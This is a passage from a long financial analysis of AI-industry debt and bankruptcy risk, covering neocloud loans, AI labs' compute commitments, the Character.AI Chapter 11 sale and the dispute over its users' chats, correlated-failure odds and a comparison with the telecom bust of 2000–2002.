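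Prepayments are cheap financing, but they require CoreWeave to deliver computing on schedule. In the third quarter it had contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of electric power but was using only a little over 1.7. Grid connections and construction could delay the rest. Special-purpose vehicles would give CoreWeave limited protection if a project went badly wrong, because $41.6 billion of its debt is recourse debt, which lets lenders pursue the company itself and not just one project's assets. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". That seems fair, though it didn't look close to default, with $9 billion on its way and rents rising.

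Nebius faces a nearer deadline. In October it took a $3.5 billion bridge loan from Citi, a short loan meant to fund a company until it can arrange a longer one. The loan lasts 364 days, and its interest margin rises every 90 days, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). The rising margin encourages Nebius to replace the loan early, perhaps by selling bonds. If it can't sell bonds in the autumn of 2027, it will be in the same position as the neocloud with the two-year loan, though $3.5 billion is a modest sum for a company with multibillion-dollar contracts from Microsoft and Meta.

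Nscale has signed take-or-pay contracts worth $103.4 billion, but Second Order by TKN counts only $2.6 billion of that as live. Nscale funds its data halls with customers' prepayments and delayed-draw loans, which lenders pay out in stages, and it collects most of its revenue only after it delivers the machines. The contracts are therefore worth very little to Nscale until it raises the money to build, and it has postponed the share sale that was meant to provide some of it.

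Smaller neoclouds show how this can go wrong. Firmus, which rents out chips in Australia and Southeast Asia, saw its planned stock market listing fall through in October, when it had up to $550 million of chip prepayments due by December. WhiteFiber had to interrupt billing for a 20-megawatt site because of work on the electrical switchgear. ChronoScale billed customers $41.5 million in the three months to August for services that cost it $45.6 million to provide, so it was losing money even before paying interest.

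Suppliers and customers often support AI companies with their own credit. In supplier financing, a company lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts so that they can buy its products. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. The neocloud TensorWave, which uses only AMD chips, relies on AMD's credit for a $6.5 billion lease in Texas. Google also backs the leases of Fluidstack, which sells computing to AI labs. These guarantees make a neocloud safer for as long as the guarantor is willing to support it. Nvidia can't support all of them forever, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asks how many young cloud providers Nvidia and the market can sustain.

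### AI labs, and why a commitment is not a debt

AI labs get their money from sales and from investors who buy shares. Shareholders can't demand their money back, so a lab can lose billions of dollars a year without defaulting. Its largest obligations are usually promises to buy computing power.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, compared with revenue of $17 billion for the quarter.

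But a commitment to buy computing differs from a debt. A borrower has already received the money and must repay it even if it spent the money on nothing useful. A company that commits to buy computing generally owes the money only as the supplier delivers, and it can use the computing to earn revenue. If the supplier never builds the data center, the customer usually doesn't have to pay for it. Some commitments also let the buyer cancel.

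The timing also makes Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments less alarming. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About half of the total, $447.5 billion, is due through 2030, and nearly all the rest from 2031 through 2045. About $213.8 billion is under agreements that Anthropic can terminate or that have not yet met their conditions for starting. However, the total excludes arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

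Some of Anthropic's long contracts have take-or-pay terms, which make a commitment much more like a debt. Once the capacity is ready, Anthropic must pay for it even if its own customers have gone elsewhere, and in a glut it probably couldn't rent the capacity out for much.

The $447.5 billion comes to an average of about $105 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year, so it would have to rise by about 55% to match the average payment, and by more to cover staff and other costs as well. It rose 47% in that quarter. If revenue stopped growing, the shortfall would be at least $37 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover that shortfall for just under four years if it were $37 billion a year. However, part of the $146.6 billion is a credit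 line, and drawing on it would create debt.

ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came mainly from notes that will convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the shares it will have to hand over. Accounting rules record that increase as an expense, although it uses no cash.

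The operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of the business. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed expensive computing bought at short notice, and also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Competition may be starting to hurt too, since lower prices and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million.

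OpenAI is privately owned and has published no comparable filing. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost a fifth below the company's own forecast. The Guardian attributes the shortfall mostly to the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI pointed to fast growth in advertising and new business in cybersecurity. Two months of flat revenue matter more for OpenAI than for most companies because it has signed contracts that make sense only if it grows quickly.

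OpenAI has had generous backers so far. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in it, and Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI. A lab in OpenAI's position would get into trouble if its take-or-pay bills outgrew its sales and investors then declined to buy more shares. Even then, its suppliers would have good reason to renegotiate. Oracle, for example, would probably do better if OpenAI paid for half of the capacity than if OpenAI went bankrupt and left Oracle with empty data centers.

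### Makers of AI applications

Application companies build products such as coding assistants, legal research tools or chatbots, using models often supplied by other companies. They own few chips and have little to offer a lender as security. Their cash comes from subscribers and venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, and they spend much of it on access to models. Most of them publish no accounts, but some of their costs appear as revenue in the accounts of suppliers such as Anthropic, which earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who paid by usage in the first nine months of 2026.

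Paying for models by usage can be dangerous for a company that charges its own customers a flat monthly fee. Suppose an application maker takes in $100 million a year and spends $70 million on models and $60 million on staff and other expenses. It loses $30 million a year, so with $45 million in the bank it has 18 months to raise more money or become profitable. If each subscriber starts using the product 30% more, revenue stays the same but the bill for models rises to $91 million, and the company has less than 11 months. Lower model prices would reduce that bill, so some of the price cuts that hurt Anthropic may be keeping application makers in business.

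These companies fail when they can't raise another round of investment. Character.AI, an application company, has gone bankrupt, but many others in the same position sell themselves or close quietly because they have no large lenders to take them to court.

### Financing in the autumn of 2026

Money became harder to raise after the summer. KSL reported on October 22 that Anthropic was the only company left on what had been a busy autumn calendar of technology listings. Switch, which operates data centers, and Nscale had delayed their share sales until later in the year, Nscale partly to answer questions from the US securities regulator. SB Energy had postponed its listing, the South Korean chip startup Elice had shelved one, and AirTrunk and Firmus had pulled or paused theirs. KSL attributed this to volatile markets and rising interest rates, which had also contributed to a steep fall in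 CoreWeave's shares and bonds.

Anthropic expected to raise nearly $70 billion in its initial public offering, but in November it shared the details with banks and then withdrew them, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Anthropic Reportedly Retracts Nearly $70 Bln IPO Plan* (2026).

Share prices had been falling for weeks. A scare about OpenAI's revenue was already unsettling investors in early October and prompted Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After the news about OpenAI's missed targets in December, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% in a day.

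A lower share price reduces how much a company can raise by selling new shares, though it doesn't directly take cash from the company. CoreWeave has a program to sell up to 35 million new shares, which would raise $3.5 billion at $100 a share but $1.75 billion at $50. To make up the difference, it would have to borrow from lenders who might be more cautious because the share price had fallen.

Those lenders were becoming more demanding. Second Order by TKN wrote in late October that the junk bond market was waiting for the US midterm elections to pass, and that neoclouds were meanwhile borrowing for short periods or against equipment. Crusoe borrowed against its gas generators. A week after the elections, CoreWeave still found junk bond yields too high. At the end of November, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) reported record prices for default insurance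 on Oracle and on SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI.

Higher interest rates alone can make a sound neocloud fragile, so lenders who charge more because they fear a default make one more likely. If the neocloud in the example could borrow at 7.25%, about the rate CoreWeave was discussing for its contract-backed loan, its coverage ratio would be 1.22. At 14.5%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds, the ratio would be 1.02, even with the same chips, customers and rent.

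### Which companies are most exposed

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are by far the least at risk of running out of money. Anthropic comes next among the companies with public accounts, because its cash and credit are about twice what it has promised to pay over the next year, though after that much depends on continued growth. OpenAI is harder to rank because it has rich backers who would lose a great deal if it failed, but its sales have stalled and its contract with Oracle alone would cost more per year, on average, than it now earns. Oracle is at greater risk than its investment-grade rating suggests, and much of that risk comes from OpenAI.

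More application makers will probably fail than any other kind of AI company, but few of them are large enough to count under the strict reading of Fink's prediction.

A large bankruptcy is most likely among the neoclouds, which have heavy debt, fixed repayment dates and no other business to support them. Nebius, for example, has to repay or replace its bridge loan by the autumn of 2027. CoreWeave is better protected than most by its contracts and its access to several kinds of loan. The weakest neoclouds are those that have signed for far more capacity than they have running and still need to raise the money to build it. A year of rising rents for computing capacity has helped all of them. Even a modest fall in rents, or a few more months without access to the bond markets, would test whether they can manage without that help.

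## The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026, seven months after Fink's remark in Washington. Its users chat with invented characters mostly for entertainment, and they design many of the characters themselves. The company had to explain its finances to a judge, so its failure is unusually well documented.

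### How the company lost its founders and its investors

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media.

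In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company, as McKim explained for NPR in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Character.AI Weighs Sale or $1B Funding Amid Rising Costs* (2025) puts that deal at $2.7 billion. Press reports at the time said the money bought out the early investors at a good profit, so they had mostly been paid long before the company went bankrupt.

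The deal resembled Microsoft's with Inflection. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such deals between early 2024 and August 2025, and noted that the startups left behind often struggled. Character.AI gave up developing its own models. By the summer of 2025, it had about 20 million monthly users and annualized revenue of $30 million, and was seeking a buyer or new investors at a valuation above $1 billion.

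By then it was also facing lawsuits over harm to children. The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI bot (Fortune, 2025). Other families have sued, claiming that their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the product, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. American states and foreign regulators opened investigations. Starting in October 2025, the company phased out open-ended chats for users under 18.

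### What it earned and what it spent

The best source on the company's finances is a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) covers it in detail. Adams also works for Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser in the bankruptcy, so he had no part in building the business. He was writing to persuade a judge that the company needed a quick sale. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays further figures from the declaration that Koebler reported.

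Character.AI's compute, the rented chips that run its models, cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on compute and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or about $7 million and $2.5 million a month. In August, revenue was $5.3 million and the operating loss was $8 million to $9 million, so total costs were $13.3 million to $14.3 million.

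| August 2026 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Advertising | 2.5 |
| Compute (January–August average) | −7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits (January–August average) | −2.5 |
| Everything else (what is left over) | −3.8 to −4.8 |
| Operating loss | −8 to −9 |

Revenue didn't even cover the average compute bill. At the full price of $9.99 a month, $2.8 million is about 280,000 subscriptions, so only around 2% of the company's roughly 12 million monthly users were paying. The rest saw advertisements. On average, each user brought in about 44 cents a month and cost the company well over a dollar.

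Each message cost Character.AI very little. In a case study, the chip maker AMD described processors as the company's biggest operating cost and put its traffic at more than a billion queries a day. If traffic was still that high in 2026, each query used about a fortieth of a cent of compute. But Adams says active users spend an average of two hours a day on the service, and most of them were using it for free. An office worker who asks a chatbot five questions a day costs much less to serve, and probably has an employer who pays.

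The $5.3 million was the company's highest monthly revenue ever, and August was the last month for which Adams gave figures. Character.AI went bankrupt while its sales were rising and its costs were falling. Advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months. The company had moved its work to cheaper chips, adapted freely available models instead of training its own, and cut staff. Many employees also quit because they doubted it would survive.

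Monthly revenue rose by about $2.8 million between July 2025 and August 2026, and average monthly spending on compute fell by $3 million from 2025 to 2026. If both trends had continued and other costs had stayed the same, the company would have broken even in roughly a year and a half, after losing about another $75 million. This rough estimate is probably too optimistic, because the number of monthly users had fallen from 20 million to 12 million, if the two counts are comparable, and revenue is harder to increase when the audience is shrinking.

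### Compute or lawsuits?

Adams blames both. In another filing, the company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it without enough cash.

Based on the declaration, the legal bills were part of the $3.8 million to $4.8 million of other costs, along with marketing and all remaining expenses. Without any of these costs, the company would still have lost about $4.2 million a month, because compute and pay alone came to $9.5 million. Koebler reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

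The lawsuits probably did more damage by discouraging investors. Losing $8 million a month is not unusual for a startup with millions of users, and an investor might well have risked $75 million on a company with rising sales. That investment would have been much harder to justify if the money could end up paying damages to bereaved families, or if a regulator could ban the product. Rijo summarizes the declaration as saying that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. Character.AI needed outside money because of its high compute costs, and the lawsuits made that money very hard to raise.

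Koebler concludes more broadly that the economics of AI don't work, and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar costs but can keep raising cash. The comparison with Anthropic is weak. Character.AI's operating loss in August was 150% to 170% of its revenue, whereas Anthropic's in the third quarter was about 3%. Anthropic mostly charges by usage, so heavy use brings in more revenue, but at Character.AI it mostly raised costs. The bankruptcy is better evidence about free consumer chatbots, particularly those whose most devoted users include children.

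### From petition to auction

Character.AI chose to sell its assets under Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company in Chapter 11 sell property with a judge's approval. This is much faster than a reorganization plan because creditors don't vote on it, and a company losing $8 million a month has good reason to prefer speed. The buyer normally takes the assets "free and clear", so the old debts stay with the bankrupt company, which pays its creditors from the sale money.

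The case began with the petition on October 12. Adams filed his declaration the next day, and the company asked the court to let it keep operating and to approve rules for an auction.

Disney had already bid $20 million as the "stalking horse". A stalking horse agrees to a price before the auction, so that the seller has an offer to fall back on and other bidders know what they have to beat. Disney's bid was for some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent license to some of its intellectual property, because it didn't want to run the chatbots. The license was non-exclusive, so others could buy and use the same technology. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, says that the license covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models.

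In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice published by Character.AI, reports that the two companies had signed an agreement on services and prepayment by September 18, 2026, more than three weeks before the petition. Rijo found that Disney had also hired Character.AI's previous chief executive before the filing. Bankruptcy judges look more closely at deals that involve insiders, who might arrange a sale that serves them better than it serves the creditors. Google had hired the founders in 2024, so this was the second time a large company had both licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its leadership.

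The judge approved the auction rules on November 4, with bids due on November 24. Without another bidder, Disney would have had its license and the app would have shut down. On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as a second stalking horse, for the app itself. The LLC offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that its owners had registered it in Delaware only the day before it was chosen. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the LLC's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy. The backer turned out to be Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

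Smirks and Pangs would have received a $350,000 breakup fee if it had lost. Such fees compensate a stalking horse for investigating a business and setting a price that rivals can then outbid. They also slightly increase the amount a rival has to offer. A rival bid of $10.2 million would have left the creditors worse off, because $350,000 of it would have gone to Smirks and Pangs.

The auction took place on December 1, and competition more than doubled the price. Smirks and Pangs won with $24.7 million in cash, a figure also reported in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI valued the whole bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), so more than $7 million of it is non-cash. Immersive Holdings bid $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration,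 and will get the app if the winner fails to complete the purchase. Because the two cash bids were so close, $24.7 million is probably near what the business was worth to interested buyers.

The price is less than five months of revenue. In August 2025 the company had hoped for a valuation of 33 times its annual revenue. The price is also less than three months of losses at the August rate, so Octave will have spent the same amount again by the spring unless it cuts costs quickly.

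### What is left for creditors

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Filers report their debts on the petition form as a range, so the total is probably in the range that runs from just above $50 million to $100 million. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash.

The creditors won't receive all of that. A company in Chapter 11 has to pay its lawyers and its current running costs before its old debts. If Character.AI kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month from the petition until the end of December, it would use up another $21 million to $24 million. However, it may have had some cash at the start and may have cut its spending since. Suppliers could easily receive less than half of what the company owes them. People with claims for damages would generally rank alongside suppliers, unless insurance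 covers those claims. Shareholders will almost certainly get nothing.

### The fight over users' chats

The most serious opposition to the sale came from state governments. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that two days after the petition, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia then set out nine conditions for handling user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's 48-page draft sale contract included none of them.

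In late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia formally objected to the proposed sale. The app's assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told characters posing as therapists or doctors about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The company also held IP addresses and risk scores for users it had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to honor requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), written for Oregon's Department of Justice. The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, refuse its breakup fee, and at least keep children's conversations out of the sale. Many of the same states had separately objected to Disney's license.

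The attorneys general have a reasonable legal argument. The company's privacy policy told users "we do not sell personal information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Section 363 restricts the sale of personal data when a company has promised its customers not to transfer it. Either the sale must be consistent with the promise, or the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman and then find that the sale would not break other laws. The attorneys general say the sale would break state consumer protection law.

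Character.AI answered that the buyer was not a data broker and would run the same app for the same users, who would expect to find their old chats there. On December 2 it also announced that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

This is a large concession, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. The states want to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 may be 18 now, with an adult account. Other children will have given a false age when they signed up. About 19 million accounts would still change hands, many containing equally private conversations between adults and chatbots.

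The judge will have to decide how much of this matters. The court first scheduled the sale hearing for December 3 and 4, then moved it to December 7 and 8. As of December 6, it had approved neither sale. The company expected both to close around December 31, two weeks after the deadline in its original plan. Rejecting the sales would not necessarily protect users better, since the company is running out of money and somebody would still have to look after the data or destroy it.

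### Does this fulfill Fink's prediction?

On the strict reading, Character.AI's bankruptcy does not fulfill Fink's prediction. The company filed under Chapter 11, but it wasn't a large AI company in the sense Fink's conversation suggests. In August, its costs were running at roughly $165 million a year, an amount Meta spends on data centers and equipment in less than half a day. In 2024, it had stopped competing to build the best model. It also didn't overinvest in the way Fink's unnamed executive described, since it rented its chips and had been cutting its use of them for two years.

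Character.AI's bankruptcy counts under the loose reading of Fink's prediction. Investors knew the company by name, it was once worth $1 billion, and it failed well before 2031. But similar companies were failing before Fink made his prediction. Builder.ai, a British startup that Microsoft had backed and investors had valued at more than $1 billion, entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. The 404 Media headline *Character.ai Bankruptcy Is First AI Bubble Domino to Fall* (Koebler, 2026) is therefore wrong.

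On the loose reading, at least one AI company has therefore gone bankrupt since March 2026. The exact number depends on which software companies that use AI count as AI companies, and on whether to include startups that sold themselves cheaply after a rival hired their leaders. The strict reading is easier to check because the bankruptcy of a company that spends billions of dollars a year would be widely reported. Oracle and CoreWeave, two of the more likely candidates, were still in business that autumn.

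## Whether one or two failures would stay one or two

Fink said he was "good with" one or two bankruptcies. That makes sense if each company fails for its own reasons, as Character.AI largely did. But the bigger AI companies buy from, sell to and borrow from many of the same firms, so whatever brings down one of them may bring down others.

### How a shared shock changes the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 15 large AI companies and each has a 10% chance of going bankrupt by 2031. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k companies fail is C(15, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of 15. The probability of one or two failures is then 61%, and the probability of five or more is about 1%.

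Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an industry-wide shock, such as a collapse in demand for computing, that raises every company's chance of failure to 55%. Otherwise, each company's chance is 5%. Each company's overall chance of failure is still 10%, and the expected number of failures is still 1.5, but the probability of five or more rises to about 10%.

| Bankruptcies among 15 companies | Independent failures | With a possible shared shock |
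|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| One or two | 61% | 45% |
| Three or four | 17% | 3% |
| Five or more | 1% | 10% |

Fink's "one or two" failures becomes less likely, while both zero and more than two become more likely. The chance of no failures doubles, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the industry is safe.

The possible shock also makes the first bankruptcy much worse news for the other companies. If failures are independent, one company's collapse leaves each of the others with a 10% chance of failing. With the possible shock, the failure of any particular company makes it 55% likely that the shock has struck, which raises each other company's chance of failing to about 33%. Lenders who reason this way will pull back from the whole industry after one default, even from companies that had no dealings with the bankrupt one.

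Different guesses about the shock would give different odds. The example also leaves out contagion, in which one company's default directly causes another's, which would make failures cluster even more.

### What ties the companies together

A few big customers support much of the industry. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* noted that chip makers, hardware suppliers and data center operators all depend on the investment decisions of five hyperscalers. Microsoft provided about 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*. OpenAI accounts for a similarly large share of Oracle's future orders. If either customer cut back, several suppliers would lose revenue at the same time.

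The race to build raises the risk that failures would spread, because the companies are all betting that AI will pay off. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that overcommitment was "leaving all firms vulnerable to disappointments in AI payoffs" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, *Bank for International Settlements warns of AI “investment bust”*, 2026).

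Suppliers have also invested in their own customers through circular financing deals, in which a chip maker or cloud company puts money into an AI company that promises to buy chips or computing from it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts their total at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and that a few companies account for most of the financing.

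Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of an AI lab's shares and guarantees $5 billion of its loans, and the lab orders $20 billion of chips. If the lab fails with half the chips undelivered, the chip maker loses its $10 billion stake and $10 billion of orders, and may also have to pay the $5 billion guarantee. A supplier with no investment in the lab would lose only the orders. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses its value when the supplier most needs the money.

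Circular deals aren't necessarily foolish, since a supplier may understand its customer's prospects better than a bank does.

Neoclouds are also linked through their collateral, even if they have never done business with each other. After one year, the neocloud in the earlier example owes $6.7 billion, and its chips are worth $8.3 billion if they lose value evenly. If a bankrupt rival's lenders sell enough chips to push prices down by 25%, the healthy neocloud's chips are worth about $6.2 billion. It then owes more than its collateral is worth, although it has missed no payments and lost no customers. Large price falls have happened before. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index in which rents for Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, before recovering in 2026.

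Finally, many of these companies borrow from the same lenders. A few large private credit managers, including Blackstone, Blue Owl and Apollo, originate most data center debt, according to *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel to disputes that might follow the boom. The guide puts private credit's outstanding loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

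When these lenders become cautious, the effect is visible across the industry. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. In October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He had some interest in saying so, because his company SpaceX has such revenue and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, but the issuance figures are consistent with his claim.

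### How one default would spread

Suppose an AI lab pays 60% of the $3.2 billion in rent that the earlier neocloud collects each year. The lab's investors refuse to put in more money, and the lab stops paying. The neocloud still has a legal claim under the take-or-pay contract, but it may be worth very little if the lab is bankrupt. The neocloud finds new customers for the idle machines at half the price, so its yearly revenue falls to $2.24 billion. After running costs of $0.8 billion, it has $1.44 billion to cover loan payments of $2.11 billion. Its $500 million in the bank covers the shortfall for about nine months.

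The neocloud's data center landlord is the next to lose money. Jeffrey Moerdler of the law firm Mintz warned that neoclouds often sign leases of 10 to 15 years, while their customers commit for anywhere from an hour to a year. Once in Chapter 11, the neocloud can reject leases it no longer wants. American law generally limits the landlord's claim for lost future rent to between one and three years' worth, and the landlord has to share what is left of the neocloud's assets with the other unsecured creditors.

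The failed company's landlord may be a special-purpose vehicle with no other tenant. Suppose it borrowed $2.4 billion at 7.75% interest to build a $3 billion data center, which it rented out for $300 million a year. When the tenant fails, the landlord loses its only income but still owes $186 million a year in interest alone.

A guarantee can keep one company's failure from spreading to others. In October 2025 TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% to build a data center in New York State for the neocloud Fluidstack. Google has agreed to take over the leases or pay a termination fee if Fluidstack defaults, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Google could easily afford the loss. It has given more than $5 billion of such guarantees through Fluidstack.

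Without a guarantor, the lenders take the building and sell it. If it brings in $1.8 billion, they lose $600 million. If $1.9 billion of the landlord's debt was senior, which gets paid first, and $0.5 billion was junior, the junior lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose about 5%. The neocloud's chip lenders could lose more. If they are still owed $6.7 billion and a hurried sale of the chips raises $5 billion, they lose $1.7 billion.

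Pension funds and insurers often supply these lenders' money, either by buying the bonds or by investing in the credit funds. A pension fund with $100 billion of assets, including $500 million of the landlord's senior debt, would lose about $26 million. That is less than 0.03% of its assets, too little to affect anyone's pension.

A credit fund is more fragile if it has borrowed. If a fund borrows $500 million from a bank to help buy $1 billion of loans to AI companies, and those loans lose 20% of their value, the fund's investors lose 40% of their money. The bank may ask for early repayment, and the fund may have to sell its good loans to raise the cash. The lab's default then makes it harder for companies that have nothing to do with AI to borrow.

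Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so they may all try to sell at once. They add that many direct-lending funds have promised to lend on demand, and borrowers are most likely to ask for these loans when money is short. Some funds were under pressure even before the AI scare of the autumn. By April, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Such limits prevent forced sales but keep investors from getting their cash when they want it.

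When one company defaults, shareholders, guarantors and junior lenders each absorb part of the loss, so less of it passes to others. Ten defaults in the same year would leave many of them unable to absorb any more.

### The telecom bust of 2000–2002

In the late 1990s, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in fiber-optic networks, mostly with borrowed money. That figure is a rough guide, since it comes from Compute Law Blog, which took it from Wikipedia. Many of the companies relied on the same mistaken claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. By 2001, about 95% of the fiber was unused.

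At least 23 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by the summer of 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed in January with $12.4 billion of debts. WorldCom filed in July with about $41 billion, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of expenses, so fraud explains part of its collapse, but honest companies in the same business were failing too.

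Some telecom bondholders recovered about 20 cents on the dollar. WorldCom's bondholders recovered about 36 cents, mostly in new bonds and shares. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganized Global Crossing for just $250 million.

Circular financing also contributed. The equipment maker Lucent lent money to the telecom company Winstar, which used it to buy Lucent's equipment. When Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt, and Lucent lost a borrower and a customer. Lucent survived, but its shares fell from more than $80 to less than $1.

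Other companies eventually made good use of the fiber. Cheap capacity helped online video spread. In 2011 Level 3 bought Global Crossing's network, and in 2024 Lumen, which by then owned Level 3, signed contracts worth billions of dollars to connect data centers for AI.

The telecom bust counts against Fink's prediction of "one or two" bankruptcies but supports his lack of alarm fairly well. Telecom shares lost about $2 trillion in value worldwide, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild and no large American bank failed.

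The comparison fails because the companies bought different kinds of assets. Fiber laid in 2000 was still useful 20 years later, so someone who bought it cheaply could wait for traffic to grow. A chip bought in 2026 may be worth very little by 2032. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of a data center's cost, so half or more of the investment could lose most of its value before demand recovered. Feeley expects creditors to find the remaining value in sites with a working power supply, and to treat the chips like perishable stock. But a glut of chips should clear faster than a glut of fiber, because old chips go out of use.

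The biggest spenders are also much stronger financially this time. WorldCom and Global Crossing depended on their telecom networks for income, whereas Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large profits from other businesses. Data centers also have little empty space. Compute Law Blog cites a vacancy rate of 2.3% in North America in mid-2025, with tenants already signed up for 73% of the capacity under construction.

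The AI boom, however, is much larger than the internet and telecom boom was. Parekh puts it at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 1.1% for internet and telecom investment at its peak and 2.2% for the railroads. If the hyperscalers stopped building, the economy would lose more demand than it did in 2001, even if none of them went bankrupt.

### What the official assessments found

Official warnings became sharper during 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", though they noted that share prices had run far ahead of what the debt market implied.

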